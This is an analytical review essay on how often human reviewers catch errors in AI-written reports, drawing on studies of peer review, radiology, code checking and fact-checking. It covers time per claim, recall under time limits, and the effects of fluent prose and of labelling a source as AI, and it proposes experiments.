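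A more serious problem is that a weakness in method is often not a false claim. A paper can accurately describe a bad way of assigning patients to treatments. To catch this, a reviewer has to know how a trial should work. Checking whether a bridge opened in 1932 is a different task, so the peer-review figures are only a rough guide to how many factual errors reviewers catch.

The low rates may reflect what reviewers were asked to do. Peer reviewers have to judge a paper's importance and clarity as well as its correctness, and the physicians and programmers also had other work to finish. The radiologists only had to find errors. They caught more, possibly because they had no other task, but their texts were also shorter and some of the errors were easier.

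In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, two of the groups reviewed the same paper under the usual conditions, but only one knew it was in a study. The number of weaknesses they found did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and the two groups together averaged 1.9. Knowing that researchers are watching doesn't seem to help reviewers much. Knowing that the paper contains planted errors might help more, but this comparison didn't test that.

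### Which errors do people miss?

Omissions are likely to be hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, and AI reviewers do struggle with them. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one faulty. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%.

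Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, as Fox and colleagues note, so the physicians didn't show the same weakness. Five physicians caught the failure to recognise ketoacidosis and at most seven caught any other error, a difference too small to mean anything with 20 people.

This is only partly reassuring, because the physicians could read the patient's message. A doctor may think of ketoacidosis while reading it, then notice that the draft doesn't mention it. Someone checking a forty-page report on a company often has no such prompt. If the report leaves out a lawsuit, the reviewer has to know about the lawsuit already or think to search for one. I expect people to do much worse on omissions of this kind, though these studies don't test them.

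Reviewers at the *BMJ* were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. In the experiment with 120 short items, people did best on hallucinated relations and worst on hallucinated attributes. The differences were small, and short items lack most of what makes a long report hard to check.

The evidence on wrong numbers and false causes is thin. Wrong measurements made up between 2% and 6% of the errors that radiologists logged in *RadMatch*. This doesn't show whether measurements are hard to check, because the share also depends on how many wrong measurements the researchers planted. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed a billing defect that produced wrong totals more often than any other defect. But they could test the program with their own numbers, while a reader can check a total in a report only if the report includes the figures that went into it.

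### How much do reviewers differ?

Reviewers differ quite a lot. In the radiology study, the best senior radiologist caught 142 of the 150 errors. The two seniors averaged 134, so the other must have caught 126, or 84%. Skill made a larger difference with the silent defects in code. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

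The *BMJ* study is large enough to estimate how much reviewers vary. For the first paper, *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 major errors found per reviewer. If every reviewer had the same independent 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, and the variance about half the actual figure. Some reviewers therefore consistently found more errors than others, because they were better at it, spent longer or were more willing to write errors down.

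In the small study by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, which gave 80 chances to catch an error. Those chances weren't independent, because physicians who read carefully tend to catch more errors than those who skim. The catch rate is therefore less certain than it would be with 80 independent chances.

We can get a rough idea of how much information is lost. The extra variance in the *BMJ* study implies a correlation of about 0.12 between any two catches by the same reviewer. If the physicians were similar, the number of independent chances would be:

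80 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.12) ≈ 59

The margin of error on a catch rate of 33% would be about 10 percentage points with 80 independent chances, and it is about 12 with 59. Researchers could make up for this modest loss of precision by recruiting more physicians.

The small number of errors is a bigger problem. Even if a thousand physicians read the same 18 drafts, we would learn only how often people catch those four errors. The four were about equally hard to catch, but they are too few to show that most errors in AI drafts are like this. Catch rates for the silent defects in code ranged from 8% to 75%.

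Suppose the catch rates for all the errors an AI might make in such replies had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible given that range. Testing only four errors would then by itself add a standard error of 12.5 points (25/√4). With the variation between physicians included, the margin of error would be about ±27 points. So the study is good evidence that physicians often miss serious errors in AI drafts, but the true average catch rate for such errors could be well under 20% or over 50%.

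### Are people less sure after they miss an error?

In the one study here that asked about confidence after each task, people were almost as confident when they had left a defect in place as when they had fixed it. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met all the requirements. Participants gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had left a silent defect in place. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, it was 4.22 and 3.94. Learning that some of their earlier programs had failed made people better at finding defects, but it didn't make their confidence a noticeably better guide to whether they had found them.

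The physicians gave their opinion of the AI drafts only once, at the end, when 15 of the 20 agreed that the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had dealt with all four errors, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent at least one reply with an error in it. We shouldn't read too much into this, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no errors and someone could reasonably think the tool was safe overall. But a hospital that asked these physicians whether the drafts were safe would have got a badly misleading answer.

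Asking people how thoroughly they checked may work better. Sixteen programmers each fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. These ratings are useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't spend more time or run more tests than those who rated themselves lower.

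Time was more strongly associated with fixing the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is probably time spent making the repair, so five more minutes would not necessarily have revealed the defects that people missed.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The average catch rate across the five studies that report one is about 42%, counting each study equally. *RadMatch* isn't included because its figures are only approximate. The average combines tasks as different as a physician removing a dangerous sentence from a reply, a radiologist spotting a misspelling and a peer reviewer criticising the design of a trial. Adding another proofreading study would raise it, and adding another peer-review study would lower it, but neither would add information about long AI reports.

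| Study | Reviewers | Text | Planted errors | What reviewers had to do | What counted as a catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 18 AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 of the 18 drafts faulty | Review and edit the drafts | Error gone from the reply they sent | 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people, from beginners to advanced programmers | Short AI-written programs | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | Produce a working program with an AI agent | Defect fixed | 39% |
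| Gertz and colleagues | 6 radiologists | 200 radiology reports | 150 errors in 100 reports | Find errors | Error detected | 80–89%, by seniority |
| *RadMatch* | 4 radiologists | Radiology reports | 0 to 7 per report | Log errors | Any error logged, planted or not | Roughly 70–87% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 peer reviewers | 1 manuscript | 8 weaknesses | Review the paper | Weakness mentioned in the review | 25% |
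| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 peer reviewers per paper | 3 manuscripts | 9 major and 5 minor errors in each | Review the paper | Major error reported in the review | 29–33% |

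## Do reviewers miss more when texts are long and time is short?

Reviewers who get no extra time for a longer text will almost certainly miss a larger share of its errors, because they can check a smaller share of its claims. It is much less clear whether they miss more in longer texts when they have enough time. None of the studies in this section varied text length while keeping the errors and the time per claim the same, so we have to estimate most of the answer from how long a check takes and how many checks a text needs.

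### How long does it take to check one claim?

To check the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932, two years late, because a flood had destroyed its eastern pier," a reviewer first has to separate the claims about the opening year, the delay and the cause. She then finds a source for each claim and decides whether the two agree.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, timed human fact-checking of short AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Software first split each answer into single claims, replaced pronouns with names, and searched the web, collecting up to ten pages for each claim. Three professional annotators then read the question and answer, went through the pages until they could judge the claim, and copied out the passage they had relied on. Each claim took an average of three minutes, at a cost of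 $2.50.

A reviewer who has to search for sources herself would probably need longer. The researchers also left out PDF files because documents of dozens of pages would have taken too much time, but a reviewer of a company report or a government study often can't avoid them. Even with the pages in front of them, the annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims either way.

Other studies report much faster work. In *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test for hallucination detectors, people labelled roughly 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. That is enough to compare a short claim with what the reviewer already knows or has on screen, but hardly enough to look anything up.

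For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour to compare AI-written biographies with Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4 to annotate, so it took about 10 to 16 minutes. The biographies contained about 34 facts on average, so each fact took about 17 to 28 seconds. The fact-checkers had one obvious place to look, and they checked three biographies of the same person together to save time.

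Their facts were also tiny. One sentence about an actress produced eight, including "ASAP is a TV show". The ChatGPT biographies contained a fact for every four or five words. At that density, a forty-page report of 20,000 words would contain about 4,500 claims instead of the 400 in the earlier examples. Time per claim is therefore meaningful only if we know how finely the researchers divided the text.

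Two more studies fall between these extremes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three students each judged 786 facts from biographies, with the whole internet available. This took about ten hours, which is 46 seconds per fact if each student worked that long, or 15 seconds if that was the total for all three. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), people compared clauses from a summary with a story of about 5,000 words and took a median of 41 seconds per clause.

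| Study | What the checker compared each claim with | Time per claim | Time for 400 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | Probably knowledge or material at hand | 10 seconds | 1 hour |
| Min and colleagues | Wikipedia | 17–28 seconds | 2–3 hours |
| Zhao and colleagues | Anything on the internet | 15–46 seconds | 2–5 hours |
| Krishna and colleagues | One story | 41 seconds | 5 hours |
| Niwa and colleagues | Up to ten web pages, already collected | 3 minutes | 20 hours |

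The last column is based on every claim taking the same time to check, which isn't the case in AI reports on technical subjects. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research reports", which AI systems write after searching and combining many sources. They note that such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and that a single claim can take hours to verify. If 40 of the 400 claims took an hour each, checking those alone would take a full working week.

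Automatic checking also takes time. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE, a checker that runs several Google searches for each fact, took almost 29 minutes per biography when it handled one fact at a time.

### What happens when time runs out?

A simple model shows how quickly recall can fall. Suppose a reviewer has T minutes for a text with n claims, and a full check takes t minutes. The share of claims she can check fully is

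c = min(1, T/(n × t))

She skims the rest. If she catches a share d of the errors among the claims she checks and a share g of the errors among those she skims, then

recall = c × d + (1 − c) × g

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and each check takes 3 minutes. She catches 90% of the errors in the claims she checks and 20% of those in the claims she skims. These catch rates are invented for illustration.

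| Claims in the text | Share fully checked | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 90% |
| 40 | 50% | 55% |
| 80 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 400 | 5% | 23.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and careful in all four rows. She would need four hours to reach 90% on the text with 80 claims.

In this model, she gives each claim either a full check or a glance. She could instead divide her hour equally and spend 45 seconds on each of the 80 claims. This would be better if a 45-second check catches more than 37.5% of errors. That seems likely when the source is open beside her and she only has to compare a number, but unlikely when she first has to search for two minutes to find something to compare.

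Recall also depends on which claims the reviewer checks. In the table, she picks them at random, or the errors are spread evenly through the text. But most people read from the beginning, and Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were significantly more likely to be wrong. Suppose the text with 80 claims contains eight errors, only one of them in the first 20 claims. A reviewer who starts at the top and has time to check only those 20 would have a recall of about 29% instead of 37.5%.

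She could also start with the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues' annotators judged that about a quarter of the claims directly answered the user's question. These claims contained 28% of the errors. If she checked all of them and skimmed the rest, her overall recall would be about 40%, barely better than if she had checked a random quarter. But she would catch 90% of the errors in the direct answers, which are presumably the ones most likely to mislead someone. Overall recall can therefore understate the benefit of choosing carefully what to check.

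### How good is a full check?

More time helps reviewers only if a full check would catch the error. For difficult claims, 90% may be far too high an estimate of how often a full check catches an error. The best evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested experts on long AI-written reports.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in areas where they had published, and AI systems wrote a report on each question. The specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and judged some of the claims in each. Judging every claim would have taken too long, so the researchers had selected claims based on their importance and their risk of being wrong.

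A quarter of the claims in each batch were hidden tests with known answers. Four fifths of the tests were real sentences that the researchers had altered to be wrong. For example, they attributed a finding to the wrong source, reversed cause and effect, or stretched a result beyond the cases it covered. They based these changes on mistakes that AI models had made in a pilot study. The remaining fifth were correct sentences with a clear citation.

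The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they knew that the batches contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. This is accuracy, not recall, but the mix of claims lets us put limits on the recall. If they accepted every correct claim, they must have caught 51% of the altered ones:

(60.8 − 20) / 80 = 51%

If they instead rejected every correct claim, they must have caught 76% (60.8/80). The true figure lies between these limits, assuming the researchers counted any verdict other than "supported" on an altered claim as correct.

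The specialists judged the truth of one claim at a time rather than reading a report from start to finish, so the result is closer to d in the model than to overall recall. With d between 51% and 76%, a reviewer with unlimited time would still miss about a quarter to a half of the errors.

People do much better when the error is simple and the evidence is in one document. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries of science fiction stories, mostly by swapping a name or adding a "not", and adjusted the surrounding text so that it didn't give the error away. People shown these 50 summaries and 50 unaltered ones judged 93% correctly when they had no help finding the relevant passage. Since half the summaries were altered, recall must have been at least 86%.

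Reviewers' skill also matters. In a similar test by Krishna and colleagues, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks, got 62% right, when guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%. Twice as much time might not have helped the Mechanical Turk workers much. The contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code had plenty of time, about 50 minutes per item, and still missed many planted bugs.

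### What else changes when a text gets longer?

The model accounts only for the number of claims. A longer text usually also has more errors, puts more distance between a claim and its evidence, and takes longer to read. Each of these could affect recall differently, and a study that only compares short documents with long ones can't separate their effects.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o made proportionally more factual errors in longer texts. They asked it for biographies of different lengths and checked the facts with an automatic checker. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were right, compared with 90.5% at around 500 words. For descriptions of other things, such as a virus, the figure fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

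This finding is about how often the language model makes mistakes. It doesn't show that people catch a smaller share of errors in long biographies, because nobody in the experiment reviewed them for errors. But it suggests that a longer text contains more errors for reviewers to miss. Suppose a 100-word biography has 20 claims and a 500-word one has 100. At the error rates above, the short one has 1.1 errors on average and the long one has 9.5. In the model of reviewing, a reviewer with an hour for each would miss about 0.1 errors in the short biography and 6.3 in the long one, which is more than 50 times as many errors in a text five times as long.

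That calculation may be too pessimistic for a report on several subjects. Zhao and colleagues tested why the error rate rose and concluded that the model was running out of facts it could state reliably. When they had it write a 200-word section about someone's career after a section on another subject, the length of the earlier section had almost no effect on the error rate. The model also made fewer mistakes when it divided 400 words between two parts of a person's life than when it used them all on one. A forty-page report that keeps moving to new topics might therefore have an error rate no higher than that of a short report, though it would still contain more errors in total.

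The extra facts in a long biography may also be harder to check. If the model's confidence in them is lower because they are obscure, a reviewer will probably also take longer to find sources for them. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

The number of errors could also affect how reviewers behave, but the radiology figures given earlier were too rough to show whether it does.

In a short text, the sentence that exposes an error is often near it. A forty-page report might name the wrong pier on page 3 and not contradict the error until page 31, when a reviewer may have forgotten the first passage.

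The same problem arises when the evidence is somewhere in a long source. Nearly all the people Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the whole source before judging a summary. They also searched it for keywords, especially when a clause was wrong. A reviewer can stop searching once she finds support for a claim, but if there is none, she has to keep looking until she is satisfied of that. Unsupported claims are therefore likely to take longer to check, so a reviewer who gives every claim the same short time may give up on the ones she is supposed to catch.

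When a reviewer gives up on checking a claim, what she does next depends on her decision threshold. She may trust the text by default and miss an error, or mark whatever she can't confirm and raise false alarms on true claims. *Real-World Summarization*, the hotel study, shows signs of the second habit. People marked errors in one-line AI summaries of hotel descriptions, with separate groups for longer and shorter descriptions. The summaries were brief in both groups, so only the effect of source length was compared. Experts who looked at a sample of the marked passages found that slightly more than half contained no error, and the problem was worse with the longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that people marked information as an error when they couldn't find it quickly.

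Oddly, two people's marks overlapped more on the longer descriptions. The agreement scores given earlier, 0.20 and 0.34, are for those descriptions, and the scores for the shorter ones were 0.11 and 0.28. Possibly both people failed to find the same information and so marked the same true statement as an error. The dataset is weak evidence, since only 24% of participants passed the researchers' attention checks, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between reviewers as a sign that they are right.

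Niwa and colleagues found that AI models also checked claims less accurately when they had to locate the relevant passage in a longer page or among several pages. People may have the same difficulty, but the study did not test this because its annotators always had to find the passage themselves.

Longer texts take more time to read, which leaves less time for checking. At 250 words a minute, a 20,000-word report takes 80 minutes to read, so a reviewer with an hour wouldn't reach the end. To include this in the model, we subtract reading time from T. If a text has 50 words per claim, the one with 80 claims takes 16 minutes to read. That leaves 44 minutes for checking, and recall falls from 37.5% to about 33%.

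Reviewers also need time to read the sources, but they only have to do most of that reading once. When people in the test by Krishna and colleagues started on a new story without help, they took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses, compared with 41 seconds per clause over the whole task. They got faster as they learned the story. A long text based on one source could therefore take less time per claim than a short one. This doesn't apply to a long report that brings in new sources in every section, and most AI research reports are probably more like that.

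### Does it help to judge one clause at a time?

If long texts overwhelm reviewers, dividing the texts into small pieces might help. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers. The summaries, some written by people and some by AI models, averaged a little over 200 words, which is long for this field but much shorter than a report.

In one version, three people each gave the whole summary a single score for how faithful it was to its source. In the other, three people each judged every clause as supported or not, and each person's score for the summary was the share of clauses they judged supported. The three scores for each summary were closer together, on average, with clause-by-clause judgements. On a 100-point scale, their average standard deviation for the stories was 6.8 points, compared with 18.5 for whole-summary scores. Across all the material,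 it was 7.8, compared with 14.0.

This shows that people agree more when they judge clauses, but not that they catch more errors. If all three people overlook the same false clause, they agree perfectly. Some of the improvement also comes from averaging, because a score built from many yes-or-no answers varies less than one overall impression, even if the reviewers are no more careful. Different people did the two versions, so some of the gap might come from who was in each group.

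There is still good reason to think that judging each clause raises recall. Reviewers can skim half of a summary when they score it as a whole, but they can't skip a clause without noticing if they have to give a verdict on each one. In the model, judging each clause pushes c towards 1, but only if reviewers have enough time. Researchers seem to avoid such work because of its cost. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries.

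A faster option is to check a random sample of clauses thoroughly. Krishna and colleagues found that scores based on half the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as scores based on all of them, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). But people disagreed more, with a standard deviation 30% to 40% higher than when they judged every clause.

Sampling tells you roughly how many errors a text has, but it doesn't find the ones in the claims you didn't check. Suppose our reviewer spends her hour on 20 claims chosen at random from 80 and finds three errors. Even if her checks are perfect, the whole text could have anywhere from 3 to about 30 errors. Knowing this might be enough for her to send the report back, but not to correct it. The researchers also warn that partial checking may work badly on texts with very few errors, and AI reports are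 likely to contain fewer errors as models improve.

### An experiment that would separate length from time

People tend to take the effect of time pressure for granted. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a study of AI systems that compare answers, calls it plausible that time limits affect human annotators, but offers this as an intuition, not a result. Testing the effect on long reports would be fairly simple, though not cheap.

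Researchers could take a forty-page AI report with 400 claims, verify all of them, and choose an eight-page section with 80 claims. They would plant 20 errors in that section and make sure that the evidence against each one was in the section itself or in sources that every reviewer receives. They would then plant errors at the same rate in the rest of the report, so that the long version wasn't cleaner than the short one. Three groups of reviewers would do the following:

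| Group | Text | Time | Time per claim | Recall the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section alone, 80 claims | 1 hour | 45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 2 | Whole report, 400 claims | 1 hour | 9 seconds | 23.5% |
| 3 | Whole report, 400 claims | 5 hours | 45 seconds | 37.5% |

The researchers would compare recall only on the 20 errors that all three groups saw. The predictions use the earlier catch rates and ignore reading time, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

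If group 2 does worse than group 1 and group 3 does as well as group 1, length matters only because it uses up time, and an organisation can fix the problem by paying for more hours. If group 3 also does worse, something else about long texts makes errors harder to catch. Reviewers may tire after several hours of checking, so the researchers should let group 3 work over several days and vary the section's place in the report from reviewer to reviewer. Reviewers may also miss an error because the passage that contradicts it is far away. The researchers could test this with a fourth group, by moving the passages that contradict some of the errors to the other end of the report.

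They would also need to record false alarms in the shared section, since reviewers with nine seconds per claim might flag anything that looks odd.

The study would need about 28 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall from 37.5% to 23.5%. This assumes the correlation of 0.12 estimated earlier from the *BMJ* data, which makes 20 errors per reviewer about as informative as six independent ones. Showing that groups 1 and 3 are nearly equal would take many more reviewers, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

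## Does fluent writing hide errors?

Several experiments suggest that a chatbot's style affects how much people trust it, but none of the experiments below shows that paid reviewers catch fewer errors when the writing is more fluent.

There is good reason to suspect that fluent writing hides errors. Students often write badly about things they haven't understood, which gives the teacher a hint about where to look. A language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so a reviewer gets no such hint.

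Fluent writing could also help reviewers by saving them time. If clumsy prose slowed a reviewer from 250 words a minute to 200, a forty-page report would take 20 minutes longer to read. In that time, she could have checked six or seven claims at three minutes each.

### Why might a false sentence seem true?

Psychologists have described two effects that could let a false claim past a reviewer. The first involves processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes in a statement. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, an essay on language models, cites Reber and Schwarz (1999) for the finding that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to process. They tested perceptual ease, such as how clearly the words stand out on the page. The essay extends the result to polished AI prose, which is plausible, but good prose and clear print are easy to read for different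 reasons, so the result may not carry over.

The second effect is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson studied in 1981. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the man in the story was Noah. Moses is also a major Old Testament figure, so the name roughly fits and people don't check it. They would probably notice the error if the question named Napoleon.

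The Moses illusion is a particular worry with AI text, though it doesn't depend on good prose. In the comparison by Iwamoto and colleagues, AI answers were more likely than newspaper articles to replace the right name with a plausible one of the same kind. Knowing the subject may not be enough to protect a reviewer from such errors, because people who fall for the illusion already know the right answer.

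Both effects would reduce the number of errors a reviewer catches, but only one would also reduce false alarms. The first reviewer from the start of the report caught 24 of 40 planted errors and wrongly flagged 8 of 400 correct claims. If fluent writing made every claim, true or false, seem less suspicious by half a standard deviation, she would catch only 16 errors but raise fewer false alarms. If it made only the false claims less suspicious by the same amount, as a well-chosen substitute name might, she would catch 16 errors and still wrongly flag 8 correct claims.

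| | Errors caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 400 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 24 | 8 | 2.31 |
| Every claim seems less suspicious | 16 | 2 | 2.31 |
| Only false claims seem less suspicious | 16 | 8 | 1.81 |

In the second row, she could return to her original results by lowering her threshold for flagging a claim. In the third row, lowering it enough to catch 24 errors again would triple her false alarms to about 24.

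### Does fluency hide errors or make up for them?

Most experiments on chatbot style ask people how credible they find the chatbot or its answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) warn in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* that research often conflates recognising that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and using it in a decision. Credibility ratings are a poor substitute for measuring any of these, since a reviewer can think highly of a report and still find its errors, or distrust it without being able to identify a false claim.

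Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied how fluently a chatbot discussed *The Lord of the Rings* and whether what it wrote was correct or hallucinated. According to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent chatbot with incorrect information as highly as a curt one with correct answers. The participants had passed a quiz on the subject, yet most reportedly didn't notice the false statements.

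This might look like proof that fluent language hides errors, but the two chatbots in that comparison differ in both style and accuracy. Here are three invented sets of ratings out of 10 that would all produce the same result:

| Chatbot | Fluency makes up for errors | Fluency hides errors | Neither style nor errors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt and correct | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Curt and wrong | 5 | 4 | 6 |
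| Fluent and correct | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Fluent and wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first set, errors lower the chatbot's rating by one point whatever its style, and good prose raises it by one point. Fluency hides the errors only in the second set, where they lower the curt chatbot's rating by two points and don't affect the fluent one's. In its headline, the university credits the fluent language, which is evidence against the third set. But the comparison can't distinguish between the first two without data on how much the errors lowered the ratings in each style.

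The finding that most people didn't notice the false statements is more relevant to reviewing, but it is evidence about fluency only if people noticed fewer of them in the fluent version. Even people who passed a quiz on the subject may not have known the particular facts that the chatbot got wrong.

Clear writing doesn't always increase trust, either. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) compared people's views of human-written and AI-generated text. People found the AI text clearer and more engaging but judged the two about equally credible, competent and trustworthy. The study is old, and the texts may have differed in more than clarity. Still, if ease of reading had a large effect on trust, we would expect people to have rated the AI text as more credible.

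### A friendly chatbot with bad health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how a chatbot's manner affected 477 people. Participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant, which gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to Penn State's account of the experiment (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

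The researchers had scripted the conversation, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a report on the study in the Russian newspaper Век. The more conversational version added greetings and small talk, referred back to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

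People trusted the more conversational version of the assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. According to Век, the conversational style didn't make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. So this isn't the effect that Reber and Schwarz described, since small talk makes an assistant seem more human without making its claims easier to read. A forty-page report also doesn't contain small talk.

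Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, however, report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that a polite chatbot made people taking a difficult quiz less susceptible to its false answers, so a pleasant style does not necessarily make people less careful. This result and the one on chattiness may both be right, because politeness and chattiness are different.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way to verify the information would help. One group had no way to verify it, one saw a cue with no working check behind it, one had to run a check before continuing, and one could choose whether to run one. The cue alone made almost no difference. People who ran the check found the information much less credible and trusted the assistant less.

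Of the 122 people who had a choice, 61 ran the check. The other 61 didn't necessarily believe the false claim, since someone who already knows that ginger can't replace chemotherapy has little reason to look it up. The people who chose to check may also have been more sceptical from the start, so the group that had to check gives better evidence of what checking does.

The researchers tested verification only on false information, so we can't tell whether the check helped people separate false claims from true ones or made them doubt everything the assistant wrote. If they had included some correct answers, they could have measured how often people wrongly doubted true claims.

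### Does it matter who seems to have made the error?

Reviewers of AI reports usually know that an AI wrote them, and this could affect what they correct, however good the prose is. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw a student who had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh. Others saw a student who had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient.

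The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade. Within each subject, the exercise was the same under both labels, so the experiment measures the effect of the supposed source and does not measure the effect of fluent writing.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades averaged 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. The distance was 14% larger with the AI label. The published figure is 22% because the researchers' statistical model puts the difference at 0.30 points instead of 0.20. Such a model usually changes the estimate only slightly when researchers assign people to groups at random, as they did here. The larger change makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.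 When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI than one from a colleague, but the researchers measured how far teachers' grades were from the fair grade, not how many teachers caught the error. If every teacher had either restored the fair grade of 8 or kept the harsh grade of 5, the averages would mean that 46% kept a colleague's grade and 53% kept an AI's. But the averages could be the same if nearly every teacher had raised the grade to a 6 or a 7.

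The error should also have been easy to notice, since the list showed that four of the five answers were correct. Some teachers may have seen that the grade was too low and assumed that the AI had a good reason for it. A reviewer of a long report could make the same assumption about a claim that looks wrong to her, but she would first have to notice the claim, which is much harder in a long report than it was in this experiment.

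Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that the Greek teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. Yet they stayed closer to its harsh grades. The 1,059 participants in an experiment by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues similarly found a scientist more credible than a chatbot on nanoparticles in sunscreen. That experiment measured whom people say they believe, but the Greek teachers' grading shows that a low opinion of AI doesn't guarantee more correction. A high trust rating also doesn't show that someone catches fewer errors.

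Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect on harsh grades to teachers' views of how able and responsible the AI was. But teachers rated the AI after grading the work, so some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred to its harsh grades the most, so people who are comfortable with AI may not be the best reviewers of it.

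A factual error, such as a wrong date, is neither harsh nor lenient, so we don't know whether reviewers would treat it like the grades where the AI label mattered or the ones where it didn't.

### What would a direct test look like?

None of these experiments planted the same errors in more and less fluent text and counted how many errors paid annotators caught. Even *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), which tested whether warnings make people more sceptical of hallucinations, measured how accurate people thought the text was rather than how many errors they caught.

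The missing evidence matters for comparisons between AI models. If reviewers miss more of the errors made by the model that writes better, they will undercount its hallucinations more and could rank it above a more accurate model.

Researchers could test whether fluent writing hides errors by preparing two versions of each passage in a report, one fluent and one clumsy, with the same claims and planted errors. A separate group of readers would confirm that the fluent version is easier to read. Each reviewer would then check a report in which half the passages are fluent and half are clumsy, and half the reviewers would see the opposite version of each passage. The researchers would count both catches and false alarms, and record how long reviewers spent on each passage in case the clumsy ones take longer to read.

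The study would need far fewer reviewers if each one saw both styles, because this would remove most of the noise from differences in reviewers' skill. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors in clumsy passages and 55% in fluent ones, and a report has 40 planted errors, 20 in each style. With the correlation of 0.12 estimated earlier, and if fluency affects everyone equally, about 70 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reviewer saw only one style, the study would need about 430 reviewers for the same chance.

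## Do tiredness and the rarity of errors lower detection?

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and tiredness may also lower detection, but most of the evidence comes from people watching displays or searching images. None of the studies below measured hour by hour what share of planted errors reviewers caught in a long text, or compared how often they caught the same false claims when errors were common and when they were rare.

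The effects of tiredness and of rare errors are easy to confuse. A reviewer who catches fewer errors in her fourth hour may be tired, or she may have stopped expecting errors because she found so few in the first three. Rest would reduce her tiredness but wouldn't change how rare the errors are.

### Two hours in front of a clock

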